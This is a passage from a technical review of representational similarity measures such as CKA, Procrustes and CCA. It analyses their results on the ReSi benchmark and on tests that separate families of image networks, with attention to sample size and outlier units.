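|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
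| Rank similarity | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Aligned cosine | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
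| Guessing | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0 |

Aligned cosine rotates one representation onto the other with Procrustes, then averages the cosine similarity between the two vectors for each example.

CKA ranks seventh of the 24 measures on output divergence here. Its advantage in language comes from doing reasonably well on many tests. The two neighbourhood measures in the table track outputs and shortcuts best, but they are barely better than guessing at detecting label randomisation. PWCCA orders BERT's layers perfectly, but its correlation with output divergence is negative, so the pairs it scores as more alike tend to have outputs that differ more.

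None of the measures in the table tracks accuracy differences well, partly because the accuracy estimates are noisy. SST-2's validation set has 872 sentences, so the standard error for a model with 92% accuracy is about 0.9 percentage points, which may be as large as the real difference between two seeds. Any measure of representational similarity is also limited because networks with dissimilar representations often function alike, as Almudévar and Ortega found with stitching.

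### Too few examples for CCA

Having only 872 sentences is a bigger problem for CCA. BERT's last layer has 768 units, so at least 87% of the canonical correlations are exactly 1 for any pair of full-rank models. PWCCA's correlation of −0.32 is therefore weak evidence of how well CCA works with enough data. SmolLM2 has 2,048 units, so CCA would give every full-rank pair a perfect score on SST-2. ReSi reports no PWCCA result for SmolLM2 on that dataset.

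PWCCA gives different results on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with 9,815 evaluation examples. Its correlation with output divergence is 0.22 for BERT, −0.17 for ALBERT and 0.53 for SmolLM2. CKA's correlations for the same models are 0.30, 0.28 and 0.08.

ReSi also contains plain CCA under another name. GULP, a measure that Boix-Adserà and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares what regularised linear regressions can predict from two representations. Its setting $\lambda$ penalises large regression weights, and ReSi uses $\lambda=0$. For two full-rank representations with $p$ units each, the formula then reduces to

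$$\mathrm{GULP}^2=2p\,(1-R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}),$$

where $R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}$ is the mean squared canonical correlation. The eigenspace overlap score, another of the 24 measures, is that same mean when the representations are centred.

GULP and the overlap score are close to plain CCA, which ignores a unit's scale, so they show how well full protection against outlier units performs. On MNLI, their correlations with output divergence are 0.35 and 0.36 for BERT, slightly better than CKA's. For ALBERT, both are −0.10. For SmolLM2, the correlation is 0.25 for GULP and −0.30 for the overlap score. The two formulas are nearly equivalent and shouldn't differ that much, so these results may be due to differences in centring or numerical errors along low-variance directions.

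When $\lambda$ is above zero, GULP weights a direction with variance $v$ by $v/(v+\lambda)$, as canonical ridge does. Boix-Adserà and colleagues used GULP to cluster networks trained on ImageNet. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, it gave the best clusters overall once its regularisation was optimised. This is consistent with its weak results in ReSi, where the regularisation was off. But tuning a measure on the task used to evaluate it gives it an advantage over measures that have no setting to tune.

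### Two versions of Procrustes

ReSi includes two Procrustes distances that differ only in preprocessing. Orthogonal Procrustes scales each centred representation to unit norm, while the size-and-shape version keeps the original scale.

| Network, dataset and test | Unit norm | Original scale |
|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE (a graph network), Flickr, output divergence | 0.63 | −0.18 |
| BERT, SST-2, output divergence | 0.40 | 0.49 |
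| ALBERT, SST-2, output divergence | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| BERT, MNLI, output divergence | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| SmolLM2, MNLI, output divergence | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| BERT, SST-2, label randomisation | 0.49 | 0.86 |

Overall scale evidently helps in some settings and hurts in others. Learning random labels may change the size of BERT's activations, which would explain the large gap in the last row. A measure that directly compares the sizes of distances between examples scores 0.91 on that test, which is consistent with this explanation.

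The choice between these two versions often matters more than the choice between CKA and Procrustes. Klabunde and colleagues leave tests of other preprocessing steps, such as standardising units or removing dominant directions, to future work. They cite Timkey and van Schijndel's results on rogue dimensions as a reason to expect an effect.

### What 45 pairs can show

Ten models give 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each model appears in nine of them. One unusual model can therefore produce a high correlation. Suppose one model differs greatly from the other nine in both its outputs and its representation, and that among those nine, differences in outputs are unrelated to differences in representation. The unusual model's nine pairs then rank as the most different in both respects, and the expected Spearman correlation over all 45 pairs is 0.48. CKA's correlation for BERT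 on SST-2 happens to be the same.

If the 45 pairs were independent, a correlation of about 0.29 would be significant at the 5% level under the usual test. By that standard, 0.48 would be strong evidence even if one model produced the whole effect. A permutation test that shuffles the ten models instead of the 45 pairs would account for the fact that pairs share models.

A small difference between measures, such as the gap of 0.08 between CKA and rank similarity, is weak evidence that one tracks model behaviour better than the other. If the pairs were independent, a correlation of 0.48 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.7. All measures use the same models, so their errors partly cancel in a comparison, but not enough to make the gap strong evidence.

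The BERT results on SST-2 may come from more than ten models, although Klabunde and colleagues describe using ten per dataset. ReSi marks a correlation of 0.24 in its output results as significant at the 1% level, which would require more than 110 independent pairs. Klabunde and colleagues had 25 pretrained versions of BERT available, so they could have used a larger sample.

In vision, the accuracy test has almost no signal. Across seven image networks and 22 of the measures, 12 of the 154 correlations on ImageNet100 are significant at the 5% level, and four of those are negative. About eight would be significant by chance. The test still counts towards the vision ranking, so part of that ranking is probably noise.

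### Why CKA might lead in language

CKA does not do badly on language models in these benchmarks, even though an outlier unit can keep it near 1 for representations that otherwise differ. There are several possible explanations, but the benchmarks test none of them directly.

ReSi evaluates the order of a measure's scores, not their size. In the shared-unit case, CKA is 0.990 if the hundred weaker directions are unrelated and 1 if they match. All scores therefore lie within 0.01, but they still rank pairs correctly as long as every pair agrees perfectly on the outlier unit. If the squared correlation on that unit varies by just 0.01 between pairs, CKA changes by as much as it would if all the other directions went from unrelated to matching.

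This explanation fits ALBERT and SmolLM2, because all copies of each start from the same pretrained model and probably share its outliers. It fits BERT less well, because its copies start from different pretrained models.

ReSi's choice of rows may also protect CKA from massive activations. For BERT and ALBERT, each row is the activation vector of a special token that the classifier reads. For SmolLM2, each row is the activation vector of the prompt's last token. Centring may remove massive activations from such rows, as it does when every row comes from the first token of a text.

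ReSi's results with activations averaged over all tokens allow a rough check. If this explanation is right, including the other tokens should lower CKA's scores more than those of Procrustes. It didn't in the label randomisation test, where CKA's mean score over BERT and ALBERT on both datasets fell from 0.72 to 0.59 and that of Procrustes fell from 0.77 to 0.59.

Alternatively, the dominant direction in these layers may encode the class. Klabunde and colleagues fine-tuned the models to choose between two or three classes and compared the layer just before the classifier. If one direction in each model separates positive from negative reviews and holds most of the variance, CKA is close to the squared correlation between the reviews' positions along that direction in the two models. CKA would then come close to comparing the models' outputs, and its emphasis on the dominant direction would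 be an advantage.

CKA's average correlation with output divergence is 0.46 on SST-2, which has two classes, and 0.22 on MNLI, which has three. The average for Procrustes also falls by about half, so the drop isn't specific to CKA. Removing the class direction and other large directions separately, then rerunning the benchmark, would test the idea properly.

CKA's lead also depends on which test counts. The table shows correlations with output divergence for all three language models.

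| Measure | BERT, SST-2 | ALBERT, SST-2 | SmolLM2, SST-2 | BERT, MNLI | ALBERT, MNLI | SmolLM2, MNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned cosine | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Distance correlation | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Linear CKA | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.26 | −0.08 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
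| Jaccard similarity | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

Distance correlation is closely related to CKA. Linear CKA gives the same score whether it is computed from inner products or from squared distances between examples. Distance correlation uses unsquared distances, so large distances count for less. It beats CKA in all six columns, usually by a small margin, which suggests that CKA's first place doesn't come from its heavier weighting of large distances.

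Aligned cosine has the highest average in the table, but it does worse when model behaviour is measured by disagreement between predicted classes. With that measure, aligned cosine scores 0.28 and CKA scores 0.51 for BERT on SST-2. For ALBERT on MNLI, aligned cosine scores −0.03 and CKA scores 0.57.

CKA fails most clearly for SmolLM2 on MNLI, where its correlation with output divergence is 0.08, while aligned cosine, linear regression and Procrustes distance at the original scale all reach at least 0.60. An outlier direction unrelated to the outputs could cause this pattern, but so could other differences between the measures. SmolLM2 is also the only decoder in ReSi, and decoders are where researchers have found the most extreme activations. CKA's overall lead in language is therefore a weak reason to choose it for larger language models.

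### Comparing several layers at once

Most ReSi tests use only the last hidden layer. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) reran the ReSi prediction tests with measures that combine several layers. The method has four steps.

1. For each layer, compute the centred table $C$ of similarities between the $N$ examples, as CKA does.
2. Multiply $C$ by a small constant $\alpha$ and add $1/N$ to every entry. With a suitable $\alpha$, no entry is negative and every row sums to 1, so the table gives the probabilities of a random walk from one example to another.
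3. Multiply the tables of several layers. An entry of the product can be large if some third example is close to one example of the pair in one layer and to the other in the next.
4. Apply CKA to the products from the two networks.

The result is called AD-CKA, after alternating diffusion, the technique used in step 3. AD-DistCorr applies the same steps to distance correlation. A simpler variant, multi-scale CKA, multiplies one layer's table by itself.

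These measures offer no extra protection against outliers. The rows and columns of $C$ sum to zero, so multiplying a layer's table by itself $t$ times gives

$$P^t=\frac1N\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}+\alpha^tC^t.$$

CKA doesn't depend on the constant or the scale, so multi-scale CKA is CKA on $C^t$. With inner products as similarities, a shared direction with singular value $\sigma$ gets weight $\sigma^{4t}$ instead of $\sigma^4$. At $t=2$, the score in the shared-unit case rises from 0.990 to 0.999999. AD-CKA similarly amplifies any direction that dominates in every layer.

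| Measure, on SST-2 | BERT, accuracy | SmolLM2, accuracy | BERT, output divergence | SmolLM2, output divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Multi-scale CKA | −0.06 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AD-CKA | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| AD-DistCorr | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Best of ReSi's 24 measures | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Multi-scale CKA puts even more weight on dominant directions than CKA but does no better, so the gains from AD-CKA probably come from the extra layers. On BERT's output divergence, both multi-layer measures do worse than plain CKA.

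Khandait and Gerken used layers spread across the network for the accuracy test and the deepest layers for the output test because these choices worked best. If they chose the layers using results from the same models, the comparison favours the new measures over those that always use the last layer. Each setting again has 45 pairs.

The results for image networks are less impressive. Multi-scale CKA had the highest correlation with accuracy differences for two ResNets, but it beat CKA by only 0.02 on each. AD-DistCorr had the highest correlations for two VGG networks, at 0.32 and 0.19. Results on graph networks were mixed.

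Khandait and Gerken also reran the hardest of Ding and colleagues' tests, in which both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds vary. AD-CKA improved the correlations with accuracy, but they remained modest. On antonyms, its Spearman correlation was 0.41, compared with 0.24 for Procrustes, the best of the three original measures. On numerical reasoning, it was 0.20, compared with 0.12 for CKA. These figures assume that Khandait and Gerken swapped the labels for Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients, because the older measures match Ding and colleagues' results only if the labels are switched back.

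### Separating families of image networks

Another kind of benchmark tests whether a measure can distinguish types of network. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared 35 image networks from six families, which differ in architecture or in whether training used labels. All the networks learned from the same photographs, and the comparison used the layer before the output.

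The main score, $d'$, is the gap between the average similarity within families and the average between families, divided by a pooled standard deviation:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}})}}.$$

| Measure | $d'$ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
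| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Among the methods that map one representation onto another, those with more freedom separated the model families less well. Soft matching can only match units between two networks, though one unit can partly match several others. Procrustes can rotate one representation to fit the other, and regression can use any linear map.

*Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, found the same order for the four measures it tested. It also covers 35 networks, apparently the same ones, so it isn't independent confirmation. The earlier paper describes RSA with Spearman's correlation and the later one with Pearson's, yet both report a $d'$ of 3.95, so the results can't show whether ranking the distances helps.

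Family membership also doesn't determine behaviour. If a convolutional network and a vision transformer classify nearly all images the same way, a measure that scores them as similar is right about their function. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that networks from different families may converge on similar representations. They also used pooled features for convolutional networks but averaged over image patches for vision transformers, and this difference could itself make the families easier to separate.

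Wu and colleagues also combined all seven measures into one similarity network, which raised $d'$ to 12.42. Their method strengthens links that several measures support and weakens isolated ones, so it tends to sharpen clusters. A higher $d'$ therefore doesn't show that the combined score tracks behaviour better.

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) address behaviour more directly in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, which compares similarity measures with behavioural measures. The studies of model families use $d'$ from that work but not its behavioural measures.

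In both ReSi and the family tests, CCA measures do poorly overall and Procrustes is rarely among the worst. RSA comes first in the family tests but doesn't stand out in ReSi. CKA is almost level with RSA in the family tests but ranks eighth for image networks in ReSi. ReSi compares networks of the same architecture, while the family tests mostly compare networks of different architectures. The family tests also didn't include neighbourhood measures, which were the best in ReSi for vision.

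### No benchmark isolates outlier units

A direct test of robustness would change a network's outlier units while keeping its function fixed, then check which measures stay the same. None of these benchmarks does this. ReSi varies seeds, labels, cues and training data, all of which can change outliers and behaviour together. The family tests vary architecture and training. Ding and colleagues' deletion test deletes the dominant directions last. Davari and colleagues held function nearly fixed, but they tested only CKA and didn't target outlier units.

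A test of sensitivity to outliers would be easy to add to ReSi, because scaling up a ReLU unit and scaling down its outgoing weights by the same factor creates an outlier without changing the model's output. Applying this to different units in each copy of a model would show how much outliers alone can change a measure's ranking of model pairs. A second set of copies could keep the outliers but alter weaker directions that affect the output, to check whether a measure that passes the first test still detects these changes.

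The choice of models would matter too. Most of ReSi's networks are small or several years old, and its largest language model, SmolLM2, has 1.7 billion parameters. Much of the evidence on extreme activations comes from models with 7 billion parameters or more, often from their middle layers, but ReSi's behavioural tests don't include models that large or any middle layers.
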